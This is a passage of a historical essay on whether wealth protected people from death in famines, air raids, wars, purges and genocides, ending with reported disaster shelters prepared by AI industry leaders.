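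Stories of individual privilege are easier to find than death rates. In 1943 the American journalist Theodore White reported on a famine in the Chinese province of Henan that may have killed 3 to 5 million people. He saw dogs eating bodies by the roadside. Before leaving the provincial capital, he attended a banquet where Nationalist officials served chicken, beef, fish and three iced cakes.

An earlier disaster in Bengal shows the same danger for people who grow food that others can take. Paul reports that the famine of 1770 killed about 35% of the population and 50% of those who worked in farming. (Both figures can be right only if farming supported no more than 70% of the population, so they are probably rough.) The famine was on the scale of the Black Death, and it seems to have been worst for the people who grew the food. The East India Company, which had taken control of Bengal's taxes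 five years earlier, kept collecting land revenue rigorously, and the total did not visibly change.

### Infection spreads from the hungry to the fed

People with enough to eat can still die in a famine. Until the twentieth century, most famine victims died of epidemic disease. *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2010) explains that hungry people travelled in search of work or charity. Malnutrition, dirt, cold and stress made them more likely to fall ill, and they carried infections to the towns and houses where they sought help.

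The Irish famine of the 1840s killed about 120 in every 1,000 people. Typhus and relapsing fever also killed doctors, clergy and relief officials who worked among the sick, contrary to Karl Marx's quip that the famine "killed poor devils only". These workers had enough food, but their work exposed them to infection, as it did the English priests who visited the dying in 1349. We can therefore infer little from their deaths about the risk to a landlord who kept away or left for England.

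Medieval England provides a test of whether infection reached the rich more generally. Kelly and Ó Gráda counted deaths from inheritance records. For unfree tenants, most of them smallholders, they used 12,378 payments by heirs on 77 manors belonging to the bishops of Winchester. For nobles, they used 1,819 royal inquiries into the estates of dead landholders between 1300 and 1349. They compared yearly changes in deaths with changes in farm labourers' real wages, which fell when a bad harvest raised the price of grain.

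A 10% fall in real wages was associated with about 5% more deaths among tenants in the same year and another 5% in the next. Among nobles, deaths clearly rose only in the following year, by about 9%. Nobles could afford bread at almost any price, so Kelly and Ó Gráda conclude that they died of diseases that had spread first among hungry peasants. The delay fits this explanation, since an epidemic takes time to spread from peasants to nobles.

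Wealth didn't help much among the tenants either. An heir's payment roughly reflects the size of the holding, and the median payment in 1317, at the peak of the Great Famine, was the same as in ordinary years. If poorer tenants had been much more likely to die, the median should have fallen.

The evidence on nobles is weaker. It covers only 45 years, and the 95% confidence interval around the 9% figure runs from about 2% to 17%. The records also show no increase in noble deaths in 1317, when deaths among tenants rose sharply. Kelly and Ó Gráda suspect that officials failed to record many noble deaths under Edward II's weak government. But the records would also show no increase if wealth had protected nobles in the worst famine of the period. Bad harvests probably endangered the rich, but the study can't show that they were in as much danger as the poor when food was scarcest.

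The link between harvests and deaths in England had largely disappeared by the late seventeenth century, even though real wages had fallen by about a third over the previous hundred years. Kelly and Ó Gráda attribute much of this change to parish poor relief, which became a national system from the 1620s. Relief gave hungry people a reason to stay at home, and parishes also quarantined infected families. In London, where public charity was less organised, high food prices continued to raise mortality for another century, despite much higher wages. The timing doesn't prove that relief was the cause, but if it was, relief also protected the taxpayers who funded it.

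Modern public health may also have made famine safer for the rich, because clean water, vaccines and delousing prevent epidemics from spreading to people who are well fed. Ó Gráda groups China's famine with those in Leningrad, Greece and the western Netherlands during the Second World War, in which hunger itself seems to have killed most of the victims. In Bengal in 1943, however, malaria was still a major cause of death. Public health services need staff and supplies, and a disaster that stopped them would again expose the well fed to epidemics.

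### When there is nothing left to buy

Infection aside, a market for scarce food strongly favours the rich. Suppose all the food goes to the highest bidders. If there is enough to keep half the population alive, the richer half survives. Someone in the richest 1% is safe until there is food for less than 1% of the population.

Deaths in real famines never follow wealth this closely, but the model shows why death rates can differ so much between rich and poor. In an epidemic, a rich person with a hazard ratio of 0.5 still has a 68% risk of death when 90% of everyone else dies. In a famine with a working market, the same person might face almost no risk of starving, because survival depends on outbidding enough other people for food.

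Markets can fail long before food runs out. When the Bengal government capped the price of rice in August 1943, many traders closed or sold secretly, so people needed connections as well as money to find a seller. In Manikganj, in the east, the cap drove all the rice out of the municipal market, while the black market charged 40 rupees a maund.

Even rich buyers in Bengal could not buy some of the food available elsewhere in India, because other provinces restricted its export. In June 1943 rice cost 30.5 rupees a maund in one Bengali market and 6.25 in Larkana, in the north-western province of Sind. Normally, traders would have shipped rice from Larkana to Bengal until the prices converged. But other provinces were reluctant to let food leave, and neighbouring Bihar banned exports without a permit. Under a plan drawn up in Delhi, Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of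 India in the year from December 1942, but it received only 44,000 tons in the first seven months.

If nobody will sell food at any price, money is no longer an entitlement to it. The landowner in the example can still eat the crop, and an official can still use a ration card while the government has food to distribute. Someone whose wealth consists of shares and bank deposits is in the labourer's position, with an income that buys no rice. They would need to have stored food and be able to keep it, or to belong to a group the government had chosen to feed.

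## Distance from targets and access to shelter: wartime bombing

Wealth helps in an air raid only if it gets people somewhere else, or under something stronger, before the bomb lands, whereas in a famine it helps as long as somebody will sell food. The rich can often manage this because they tend to live further from docks and factories, in sturdier and less crowded buildings, and can afford to leave town.

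The Blitz, Germany's bombing campaign against Britain in 1940–41, is a good test because London's boroughs counted their dead. Over the whole war, enemy action killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, roughly half of them in the London region.

### Rich and poor boroughs

The first heavy raid, on 7 September 1940, hit the docks and packed streets of London's East End. Working-class districts suffered disproportionately in the early months, according to Field's *Nights Underground in Darkest London*, but the pattern was less clear by the end of the year. Bermondsey, a poor riverside borough, had the highest death rate for 1940, with 5.2 air-raid deaths per 1,000 people, twice the county average of 2.59 (London County Council, 1944). Shoreditch, also poor, was second with 4.9, and Chelsea, one of the richest boroughs in London, was third with 4.8.

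*London Blitz* (Bryant, 2021) compiles bomb counts, deaths and population for every inner London borough. The table shows death rates for the whole campaign, calculated from those figures. The first five boroughs listed were among London's richest, and the other six were among its poorest.

| Borough | Deaths per 1,000 pre-war residents | Deaths per 1,000 people living there during the Blitz | Bombs per square mile | Houses destroyed per 1,000 |
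|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea | 6.7 | 12.5 | 248 | 43 |
| Westminster | 6.4 | 11.2 | 329 | 42 |
| St Marylebone | 3.9 | 6.7 | 178 | 23 |
| Hampstead | 1.6 | 2.3 | 98 | 14 |
| Kensington | 1.4 | 2.3 | 155 | 29 |
| Bermondsey | 6.3 | 11.6 | 373 | 100 |
| Shoreditch | 5.2 | 9.8 | 285 | 214 |
| Southwark | 4.8 | 8.6 | 342 | 34 |
| Poplar | 4.7 | 9.5 | 208 | 111 |
| Stepney | 3.1 | 6.6 | 442 | 165 |
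| Bethnal Green | 2.9 | 5.1 | 242 | 55 |

Together, the poor boroughs had 4.3 deaths per 1,000 pre-war residents and the rich ones 3.6, a ratio of 1.2. Among people living there during the raids, the ratio was 1.4, about the same as the class gap in the 1918 influenza. The second ratio is higher because the poor boroughs emptied faster. By the end of May 1941, Stepney had 65% fewer people than before the war, and Kensington had 43% fewer.

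The differences among the rich boroughs were much larger than this. Neighbouring Kensington and Chelsea both had about 46 people per acre during the Blitz, but Chelsea's death rate was almost five times Kensington's. Chelsea received 60% more bombs per square mile, and each bomb killed, on average, more than three times as many people. Chelsea covers only about one square mile, so a few direct hits on crowded buildings could account for much of the difference.

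In London, distance from the centre mattered more than wealth. Titmuss (1950), in *Problems of Social Policy*, the official history of Britain's wartime social services, reports that casualty rates in outlying boroughs such as Wandsworth, Hampstead and Hammersmith were about a third of those in the central boroughs of Bermondsey, Finsbury and Westminster. Both groups include rich and poor places. Moving a few miles could therefore make people much safer, even if they did not move to an expensive area.

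The bombing also seems to have shifted towards the West End. Over the whole Blitz, Stepney received a third more bombs per square mile than Westminster, but from November 1940 Westminster received a greater weight of bombs per acre, 50 kg against Stepney's 41 kg. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on the number of bombs and the second on their weight. In 1944, when Germany attacked London with flying bombs and rockets, deaths were more widely spread than in 1940 but still far from even. Chelsea had 3.2 deaths per 1,000 and Bermondsey 2.9, while Deptford, another working-class borough, had the highest rate, at 4.7.

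### Was the danger shared?

Many people in Britain came to believe that rich and poor had faced the bombs together. Titmuss thought this belief helped to create the post-war welfare state: "If dangers were to be shared, then resources should also be shared." Baldwin, a later historian, wrote that the raids blighted "Bloomsbury as thoroughly as Brixton" (quoted in Heldring, Robinson and Whitfill, 2022, *The Second World War, Inequality and the Social Contract in Britain*).

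The borough figures support Baldwin's comparison, and Bloomsbury may even have fared worse. Holborn, which contained much of Bloomsbury, had 8.1 deaths per 1,000 pre-war residents, while Lambeth, which contained Brixton, had 4.8. Outside London the danger was probably less evenly shared. Heldring and colleagues argue that raids on northern England concentrated on ports and industrial centres, while those in the south also hit residential and rural areas. However, they measured wealth and votes, not deaths by class.

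But like the parish totals for London's plagues, these averages don't separate rich residents from their servants and poorer neighbours. Deaths were probably counted by where they happened, in which case the averages also include visitors and people who had come to the West End to shelter.

The gap between rich and poor boroughs was much wider for homes lost than for deaths. The poor boroughs in the table lost about 111 houses per 1,000, nearly four times the rate of about 30 in the rich ones. Field says that the badly built housing of working-class districts often collapsed from blast alone. Westminster had three-quarters as many bombs per square mile as Stepney, but the share of its houses lost was only a quarter of Stepney's. Some of Westminster's bombs must have landed in parks and on offices, so better construction is only part of the explanation. People could survive the loss of a house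 if they were in a shelter or had already left. Titmuss estimates that for every civilian killed, 35 people lost the use of their homes, at least for a time.

### Who could leave

Before the war, British officials expected bombing to kill far more people than the Blitz did. One estimate was that a sixty-day attack would kill 600,000. The government therefore offered to move schoolchildren, mothers with young children and some other vulnerable groups out of the cities, and about 1.5 million people accepted in September 1939.

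Titmuss calculates that about 2 million others made their own arrangements that summer. More than half had reserved rooms at least seven months before war broke out. In Devon, private evacuees outnumbered official ones by about seven to one. Titmuss suggests that many families used the government scheme because they had no relatives in the country and "no money to buy or hire safety". This implies the private evacuees were better off on average, but nobody recorded their incomes, and Titmuss admits to knowing nothing about them.

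Many people left too early. No heavy raids came in 1939, and by January 1940 nearly nine in ten of the mothers evacuated by the government in England and Wales had gone home, along with 44% of the children who had travelled without their parents. Titmuss thinks as many as 40% of private evacuees may also have returned by the end of September 1939, almost a year before the Blitz. Families with a second home or relatives to stay with could presumably stay away longer or leave again more easily.

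The state then made it cheaper to leave. From June 1940 it gave free travel to mothers with young children if they found their own lodgings, and it paid the householders who took them in. By February 1941 about 1.4 million people were living in government billets, including some whose homes had been bombed. With this help, a poor family could get much of the protection that rich families had arranged privately.

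Hospital records suggest that evacuation saved lives. Between January 1940 and June 1944, girls under 15 entered hospital with air-raid injuries at 41% of the rate of women aged 15 to 64, and boys at 49%. Titmuss attributes these low rates to evacuation. Men aged 15 to 64 had a rate 85% higher than women of the same age, probably because civil defence and other duties kept them out at night. Unlike the borough averages, these figures compare groups of individuals, but they group them by age and sex, not by class.

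Sending children abroad depended more heavily on private means. According to *The Encircling Front*, a chapter of the same official history, the government received applications for 211,000 children within about two weeks in the summer of 1940 but sent only 2,664. About 11,000 more people, most of them children, went by private arrangement, which usually required a sponsor overseas and money for the passage. Some adults had already gone. In 1941 *The Times* reported that a bank in Bermuda had an embarrassing surplus of deposits, almost all from temporary residents.

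The voyage could be more dangerous than staying. On 17 September 1940 the liner *City of Benares* sank, killing 73 children from the government scheme. About 27 of every 1,000 children the scheme sent died, more than eight times London's death rate over the whole Blitz. All these deaths came from one sinking, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk that parents could have expected. But the sinking shows that flight can replace one danger with another, as it did for Edward III's daughter in 1348.

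People have paid to escape more recent bombardments too. In early 2024 an Egyptian travel company charged Palestinians about $5,000 for each adult who left Gaza through the Rafah crossing. Most families could not afford this, and the route closed that May when Israeli forces took control of it. In Ukraine the law was a greater barrier than cost for many people, because from February 2022 the government barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. These barriers affected who could escape, but they are not evidence of how death rates differed by income.

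### Shelter at home and underground

British shelter policy favoured people with gardens. The government thought deep shelters that could withstand a direct hit would cost too much, and it feared that people would refuse to come out of them, so it preferred small shelters that families could put up in their back gardens. In districts of tenements and flats, councils built brick shelters at street level. According to Field, many of these were so badly made that people soon stopped using them, and provision was worst in the poor areas where officials most feared panic.

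A garden did not guarantee a usable shelter. In Acton, in west London, about 1,000 garden shelters were flooded in the spring of 1939. Bermondsey's council had trouble building shelters because of local conditions, and planned to use the space under railway arches. Bryant finds that preparations varied greatly between boroughs, often along party lines, so people's protection depended partly on their council.

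East Enders looked for better shelter. As many as 14,000 people at a time squeezed into the Tilbury, a goods depot in Stepney with a few earth buckets for lavatories. Others went to the reinforced basements of West End shops. Phil Piratin, a Communist councillor from Stepney, led a sit-in at the Savoy hotel's luxurious shelter. The government had refused to let people shelter in Underground stations, but crowds went in anyway, and the authorities gave way in the second week of heavy raids. By mid-September, about 150,000 people a night were sleeping in the stations.

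It is hard to know how much these differences in shelter affected death rates. A count in early November 1940 found 9% of Londoners in public shelters, 4% in Underground stations and 27% in household shelters. The other 60% spent the night elsewhere, many presumably in bed. Bombs killed people even underground, including many at several stations, such as Bank and Balham, and more than 30 in March 1941 at the Café de Paris, a fashionable basement nightclub in the West End.

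### When bombers aim at crowded housing

Crowding increases the number of people a bomb can hurt, but it doesn't necessarily increase the risk to each of them. In London in early 1941, a ton of bombs caused about 3 casualties where fewer than 5 people lived on each acre, and about 20 where more than 40 did. Casualties per ton rose about sevenfold, while population density rose at least eightfold, so if every acre had received the same weight of bombs, each resident would have faced about the same risk.

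Crowding puts each resident in more danger when attackers target areas because they are crowded, or when fire can spread from house to house. Both happened in Germany and Japan, where air raids killed far more civilians than in Britain. *The Blitz Companion* (Clapson, 2019) makes the same comparison between Britain and other countries generally.

In February 1942 the British Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Its planners favoured densely built working-class housing as a target, because bombs would destroy more homes there and fires would spread more easily than among suburban villas with gardens. Workers in London had been in danger largely because they lived near docks and factories, whereas in German cities workers' homes were now targets.

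British and American raids on Hamburg in late July and early August 1943 killed roughly 35,000 to 40,000 people, over 2% of the city's population, compared with about 0.3% of inner London's population in the whole Blitz. Most of Hamburg's deaths came on the night of 27–28 July, when separate fires merged into a firestorm in the crowded workers' districts east of the centre, such as Hammerbrook and Hamm. Many people died in cellars, which protected them from blast but filled with heat and carbon monoxide. Harvestehude, a wealthy district beside the Alster lake, survived largely intact.

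Two American raids on Tokyo allow a closer comparison between poorer and richer districts. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, bombers burned about 16 square miles of the low-lying eastern wards, where working families lived in closely packed wooden houses, and killed some 80,000 to 100,000 people. On 25–26 May they burned a slightly larger area, including much of the more prosperous west and buildings in the grounds of the Imperial Palace, and killed between 3,000 and 4,000 people.

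Wealth can't explain all of this difference. By May many people had left Tokyo, and those who remained had learned to run from fires instead of fighting them. The western districts also had more open space. Still, the raids show that the area destroyed can be a misleading measure of danger, because the better-off residents lost their homes too, but far fewer people died.

### Hiroshima

The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 left people almost no time to act. The authorities had lifted an earlier air-raid warning before the bomb exploded about 600 metres above the city centre. The American government estimated that it killed about 86% of the people within a kilometre of the point below the explosion, 27% of those between 1 and 2.5 kilometres away, and 2% of those between 2.5 and 5 kilometres away.

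The type of building also made a large difference. People in concrete buildings had an even chance of surviving about 200 metres from the centre, while people outdoors had to be about 2 kilometres away for the same chance. Eizo Nomura, who worked for a fuel-rationing association, survived in the basement of a concrete building 170 metres from the centre.

In Hiroshima, class could affect survival only by influencing where people were when the bomb exploded at 8:15 that morning. The authorities had sent about 8,000 schoolchildren to clear firebreaks, many of them in the open near the centre, and around 6,000 died. High rank did not reliably keep people away from the blast. The mayor, Senkichi Awaya, died at home. The prefectural governor, Genshin Takano, survived because he was out of the city on official business.

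## When rank raises the risk: officers, purges and genocide

Plague, famine and most bombing killed people because of where they were and what they could get, and money usually helped with both. But high status can also endanger people. A rank may carry dangerous duties, as it did for the rich citizens who stayed to govern Carmagnola in 1630, or an enemy may choose victims by their wealth, education or office.

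### Nobles in battle

European nobles were less likely than other people to die of plague, but many of them fought for a living. *Longevity and the Rise of the West* (Cummins, 2014) estimates from noble family trees that about 30% of noble men died in battle before 1550 and less than 5% afterwards.

The estimate relies on the timing of deaths. If many nobles died on the same day, a battle is the likeliest reason. To judge how many deaths are too many for coincidence, Cummins adapted the birthday problem, the puzzle of how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. If n nobles died on known dates in one year, and the deaths fell at random, then

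P(no two on the same day) = 364/365 × 363/365 × … × (366 − n)/365

For 30 deaths this comes to about 0.3, so the chance that at least two nobles died on the same day is 70%. The chance that three did is only about 3%. Cummins classed deaths as probably violent when the chance of that many falling on one day at random was below 50%. The largest clusters clearly came from battles. The family trees give an exact date for 148 deaths in 1513, and 88 of them fell on 9 September, the day of the Battle of Flodden between England and Scotland. In 1415, 83 of 154 fell on the day of the Battle of Agincourt.

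The even-chance threshold is loose, so the method must count some deaths that merely coincided with a battle as battle deaths. It also misses nobles who died in small skirmishes or weeks later from their wounds, and families may have remembered the exact date of a death in a famous battle better than that of a death in bed. Reassuringly, the method finds far fewer violent deaths among women, with no trend over time. The 30% figure is therefore rough, but the later fall is probably real. The 30% can't be turned into a relative risk, because few records of individual commoners' deaths survive from before 1538.

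Nobles kept leading armies after 1550. One explanation for the fall in their battle deaths is that armies came to depend on infantry and artillery instead of noble cavalry, and noble commanders moved behind the front line.

### British officers in the First World War

In the First World War, junior officers again fought at the front. In *Surviving the Deluge*, Bailey, Hatton and Inwood (2022) calculated death rates from British army returns.

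| | Officers | Other ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per 1,000 each month | 5.76 | 3.12 |
| Chance of death if serving from August 1914 to the end of the war | 26% | 15% |
| Chance of death if serving from March 1916 to the end of the war | 17% | 10% |

Officers died at about 1.85 times the rate of other ranks. *Jay M. Winter, Cambridge University, on Vera Brittain* explains that trench warfare put officers in more danger than the men they led, and that most officers came from the social elite.

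Men from elite schools and universities also died at high rates. *A Lost Generation* (Whittaker, 2025) reports Winter's estimates that about one in eight British servicemen died, compared with nearly one in five of those who had attended Oxford or Cambridge and one in four of the youngest among them. The rate for former pupils of public schools, which are expensive private schools, was also about one in five.

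Cambridge's own count was lower. Its vice-chancellor reported that 2,382 (16%) of the 14,840 members who had served by 1 October 1918 were dead, according to a New Zealand newspaper, the Press (1918). Another 472 were missing or prisoners, and the war had six weeks left, so the final figure was probably somewhat higher. It would still have been well above the average for all servicemen.

Men of higher social class were at greater risk partly because they were more likely to be sent to fight. By February 1916, about 42% of professional men and 40% of workers in finance and commerce had enlisted, compared with 28% of industrial workers. Army doctors also rejected more working-class men or passed them only for duty at home. The good health that would have helped a middle-class man survive an epidemic made him more likely to fight, and his education made him more likely to become an officer.

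Among ordinary soldiers, a privileged background made little difference to survival. Bailey and colleagues linked the service records of about 2,400 men born in the 1890s to their childhood homes in the 1901 census. Men from white-collar families were, if anything, less likely to be killed or wounded than those from blue-collar families. A man's branch of the army mattered much more. An infantryman who enlisted at the start of the war and stayed in the army had a 29% chance of being killed in action, higher than the average officer's 26% chance of dying from any cause.

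Even the gap in death rates between officers and men was not universal. Whittaker studied former pupils of Colfe's, a mostly lower-middle-class grammar school in south-east London, and found that officers and other ranks died at about the same rate. Many of the school's officers had risen from the ranks, so they already had battle experience, and they tended to receive their commissions late in the war. Evidence from other armies is also mixed. Bailey and colleagues cite a study of French conscripts in which the sons of white-collar fathers had a lower risk of death, and an Australian study in which men with an elite education had a higher risk.

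Although officers died at a higher rate, most of the army's dead were men from the ranks. Officers made up under 4% of the army at its largest and about 6% of its deaths.

### When poorer communities do the fighting

In later American wars, losses fell more heavily on poorer places. *America's Casualty Gap*, by the political scientists Kriner and Shen, matched the hometowns of more than 400,000 American war dead to census data. The table shows the share of deaths from communities at each end of the income scale.

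| War | Poorest three tenths of communities | Richest three tenths of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | 35% | 25% |
| Vietnam | 36% | 26% |
| Iraq | 38% | 23% |

If the poorer and richer communities had similar populations, people from the poorer ones were about 1.4 times as likely to die in Korea and Vietnam and about 1.65 times as likely in Iraq. There was almost no such gap in the Second World War. The University of Minnesota's *America's uneven war toll* found that median household income in the quarter of communities with the most casualties was lower than in the rest by $5,000 in the Korean War, $8,200 in Vietnam and more than $11,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan, in today's dollars.

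These figures describe communities, not individual soldiers, but they suggest that all American communities once shared the danger of war and that richer ones could later largely avoid it. In *Invisible Inequality*, Kriner and Shen quote several writers who blame this change on the volunteer army, because it attracts people with few other opportunities. The volunteer army can't be the whole explanation, because the gap already existed during the Korean and Vietnam wars, when the United States still had a draft.

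### When someone chooses the victims

A rich man could avoid an officer's risk by not becoming an officer, but he has no such choice if an enemy wants to kill him for being rich. Wealth protects people against indiscriminate danger, but it can endanger them when killers choose their victims, because it provides a motive and makes the victims easier to find.

The two kinds of danger can also occur together. Suppose hunger and disease kill 20% of the general population but only 10% of the rich, and a regime then executes 1% of the surviving general population and 12% of the surviving rich. Both groups have a 79% chance of survival, because the executions cancel the whole benefit of better food and housing. If the regime executes more than 12% of the surviving rich, the rich do worse than everyone else.

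Joseph Stalin's purges in the Soviet Union were especially dangerous for people of high rank. In 1956 his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, told a party congress that 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected to the Central Committee in 1934 (70%) had been arrested and shot, mostly in 1937–38. Soviet records show about 682,000 executions in those two years, or less than 1% of the adult population, so Central Committee members faced roughly a hundred times the average adult's risk. The state that killed them had also granted their privileges, and it already had their names and addresses. Most of the people it executed, though, were not members of the elite.

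### Cambodia, 1975–79

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. It forced people out of the cities, closed the secondary schools and made the population work on collective farms. Heuveline, in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, estimates that the political events of the 1970s killed more than two million Cambodians, out of a population of fewer than eight million. They died from violence, hunger and disease.

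Survivors widely reported that the regime targeted educated and urban people. De Walque (2004) tested this in *The Long-Term Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia*, using a national survey from 2000 that asked 15,557 women aged 15 to 49 about their 78,852 brothers and sisters. The survey did not record the siblings' own education or where they lived, so de Walque judged each family's status by where the surviving sister grew up and whether she had attended secondary school before 1975, which few Cambodian girls did.

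The table shows the share of siblings who died between 1975 and 1979.

| Family background | All siblings | Brothers | Sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 8.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| Urban | 14.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Surviving sister had no secondary education | 10.7% | 14.7% | 6.8% |
| Surviving sister had secondary education | 16.4% | 25.5% | 8.0% |

People from urban families were about 1.7 times as likely to die as those from rural ones. Men who had a sister with secondary education were at higher risk by a similar factor, but for women the difference was not statistically significant. The risk was highest for people from educated urban families, at 22.3%, more than twice the 10.2% for those from less educated rural families.

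The ages of the dead help to separate execution from other causes. Hunger and disease usually kill young children first, but among people aged 20 to 24 in 1975, 23% of men and 7% of women died, which suggests a great deal of violence against young men. The education gap was concentrated among adults, as one would expect if the regime was killing educated people. The urban gap appeared at every age, which de Walque suggests may be explained by the forced evacuation of the cities. Some urban deaths may therefore have come from hunger and hardship in the countryside rather than targeted killing.

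The survey could include a family only if at least one sister was still alive in 2000, so it missed families that the regime had wiped out. De Walque compared the survey with Heuveline's reconstruction of the population and found that the survey captured only 28 to 65% of the deaths, depending on age and sex. The death rates in the table are therefore much too low. The gaps between groups are probably too small as well, because families with the highest death rates were the most likely to die out.

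The survey measured education and urban background, not wealth, so it can't show how a rich landowner fared compared with a poor teacher. But in most developing countries, educated and urban people live longer than others in peacetime. In Cambodia this advantage disappeared even for infants, and educated men became much more likely to die than other men.

### Rwanda, 1994

Between April and July 1994, Rwandan soldiers, police and militias killed between 500,000 and 800,000 Tutsi, about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi. They also killed many Hutu opponents of the government. *The Demographic and Socio-economic Distribution of Excess Mortality during the 1994 Genocide* (de Walque and Verwimp, 2010) applies the same method to a Rwandan survey with information on 44,727 siblings, but gives more weight to families with few surviving sisters to reduce the bias from counting only families with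 survivors.

About 12.7% of the siblings died in 1994 from all causes, including war and disease. With age, sex and the other measure of status held constant, people with a sister in a town were about 3 percentage points more likely to die than those with a sister in the countryside. Having a sister with some secondary education raised the risk by 4.9 points, making it roughly 1.4 times as high. In 1990, before the genocide, neither group had a noticeably higher death rate.

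The survey did not record ethnicity, because the Rwandan government no longer allowed it. This is a serious problem, since Tutsi were more likely than Hutu to be educated and to live in towns. Educated people might have died more often only because more of them were Tutsi.

Other studies suggest that wealth also mattered. De Walque and Verwimp cite a small study from southern Rwanda in which older and wealthier people were more likely to be killed, after adjustment for ethnicity. In neighbouring Burundi, people with more livestock and education were at greater risk in the massacres of 1993. But a study of Sierra Leone's civil war found no link between education and victimisation, although traditional chiefs were more likely to be targets. So the killers' aims determine which kinds of status are dangerous.

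In Rwanda, ethnicity affected the risk of death far more than class did. A rise of 5 percentage points is small compared with the killing of three-quarters of all Tutsi, and a poor Tutsi farmer was in much greater danger than most educated Hutu. Genocides do not always target the rich, but wealth may do little to protect rich members of the group under attack.

### Buying a way out

People a regime targets can still survive if they escape its reach. In de Walque's Cambodian data, 5.1% of siblings died in families where the surviving sister had previously lived abroad, compared with 9.6% in other families. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only 130 women and the survey did not record when they left.

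Money more clearly helped Jews leave Nazi Germany. About 523,000 Jews lived in Germany when Adolf Hitler took power in January 1933, and roughly 282,000 had left by September 1939. At first the government wanted Jews to emigrate, and wealthier families had more places to go. Britain, which governed Palestine, restricted the entry of workers there but had a separate visa for people with at least £1,000.

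A great fortune could sometimes buy release from custody. The Nazis arrested the banker Louis de Rothschild after they took over Austria in March 1938. They let him leave more than a year later, once his family agreed to give up its Austrian businesses.

But emigration became steadily more expensive. An existing tax took a quarter of wealthy emigrants' assets, and in 1934 the government lowered the threshold from 200,000 marks to 50,000. Emigrants also lost money when they exchanged their remaining marks for foreign currency, about 20% in early 1934 and 96% by September 1939. In early 1934, a family with 100,000 marks could have kept about 80,000 marks' worth. By September 1939, the tax and the exchange loss would have left it with 3,000. Families with a business or a large house therefore had a reason to stay and hope that the persecution would ease, although each year of delay made leaving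 harder.

People with money also needed a country that would let them in. The United States admitted at most 27,370 immigrants a year from Germany and Austria combined, and by June 1939 about 300,000 people were on the waiting list. Applicants had to show that they could support themselves or had a sponsor, so money helped them qualify but did not increase the number of places.

In May 1939 the liner *St. Louis* left Hamburg for Cuba with 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees. Most had paid for landing permits that Cuba had already cancelled. Cuba let only 28 people ashore, the United States refused to take the others, and the ship returned to Europe. Britain accepted 288 passengers, and all but one survived the war. Another 620 went to France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which Germany invaded a year later, and 254 of them died in the Holocaust. All the passengers had been able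 to pay for the same voyage, but their chance of survival depended largely on which country took them in.

In October 1941 the Nazi government banned Jewish emigration from Germany and began large-scale deportations to the east. About 163,000 Jews were still in the country, many of them elderly, and most did not survive. After the ban, Jews with money could still pay for forged papers or a hiding place, but not for legal emigration.

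## What private protection depends on: staff, supplies and order

Money could buy a hiding place in wartime Germany, but the person inside still needed someone to bring food and keep the secret. A billionaire's shelter also depends on other people, and on more of them. Several of the people who build AI have prepared for disaster, but the published evidence supports a weaker claim than Harrison Dupré's conclusion, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, that they have everything they might need to survive the consequences of their own work.

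### What AI leaders have prepared

In 2016 Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* that he had stored guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. He also had land at Big Sur, on the Californian coast. According to the magazine, as quoted by SFist (2016), his backup plan if a pandemic came was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

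Later accounts extended this plan to other disasters. In the Pulitzer Center's version, the two men would leave in any general collapse, including one caused by "rampaging AI". Altman had named an AI attack and nuclear war as other popular disaster scenarios, but *The New Yorker* mentioned the flight only as a plan for a pandemic.

Altman has since denied owning a bunker. At a 2023 conference, according to Business Insider, he said he had only "structures" and joked that a bunker wouldn't help in an AI apocalypse. Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again'* quotes a 2025 podcast in which he described heavily reinforced concrete basements, though he still wouldn't call them a bunker. In November 2026 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on AI leaders' preparations. According to the summary in РБК's *Техномиллиардеры Цукерберг, Альтман и Маск готовятся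 к возможному концу цивилизации из-за ИИ* (2026), Altman has weapons, gold and medicines, much the same list as ten years earlier.

The best-documented shelter is Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg's, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. *Wired* obtained plans for an underground space of about 5,000 square feet with an escape hatch and what looked like a blast-resistant door. Smith (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound*, reports that it would have its own energy and food supplies. Homes & Property's *Mark Zuckerberg’s controversial £212 million Hawai’i compound* also mentions a water supply and food grown on the estate. The estate has since expanded to more than 2,300 acres, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg calls the space "a little shelter" and compares it to a basement. He may be telling the truth about its purpose, since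 Kauai has hurricanes, but it would be useful in other disasters too.

Other reports are weaker. The journalist Karen Hao, citing people who were present, reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, meaning AI as capable as people in all areas. According to Fortune (2025), Sutskever expected governments to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection. The bunker was therefore meant at least partly to protect them from other people. There is no evidence that OpenAI built it.

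Reports differ on how far people at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have gone in seeking refuges. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) says some employees are scouting remote properties for private refuges. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), summarising *The Wall Street Journal*, says the company discussed buying remote land in the United States in its early days, but mentions no purchase. The Korea Daily also says that foundations linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, an early investor in Anthropic, discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building shelters there for a disaster that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. They never carried out the plan.

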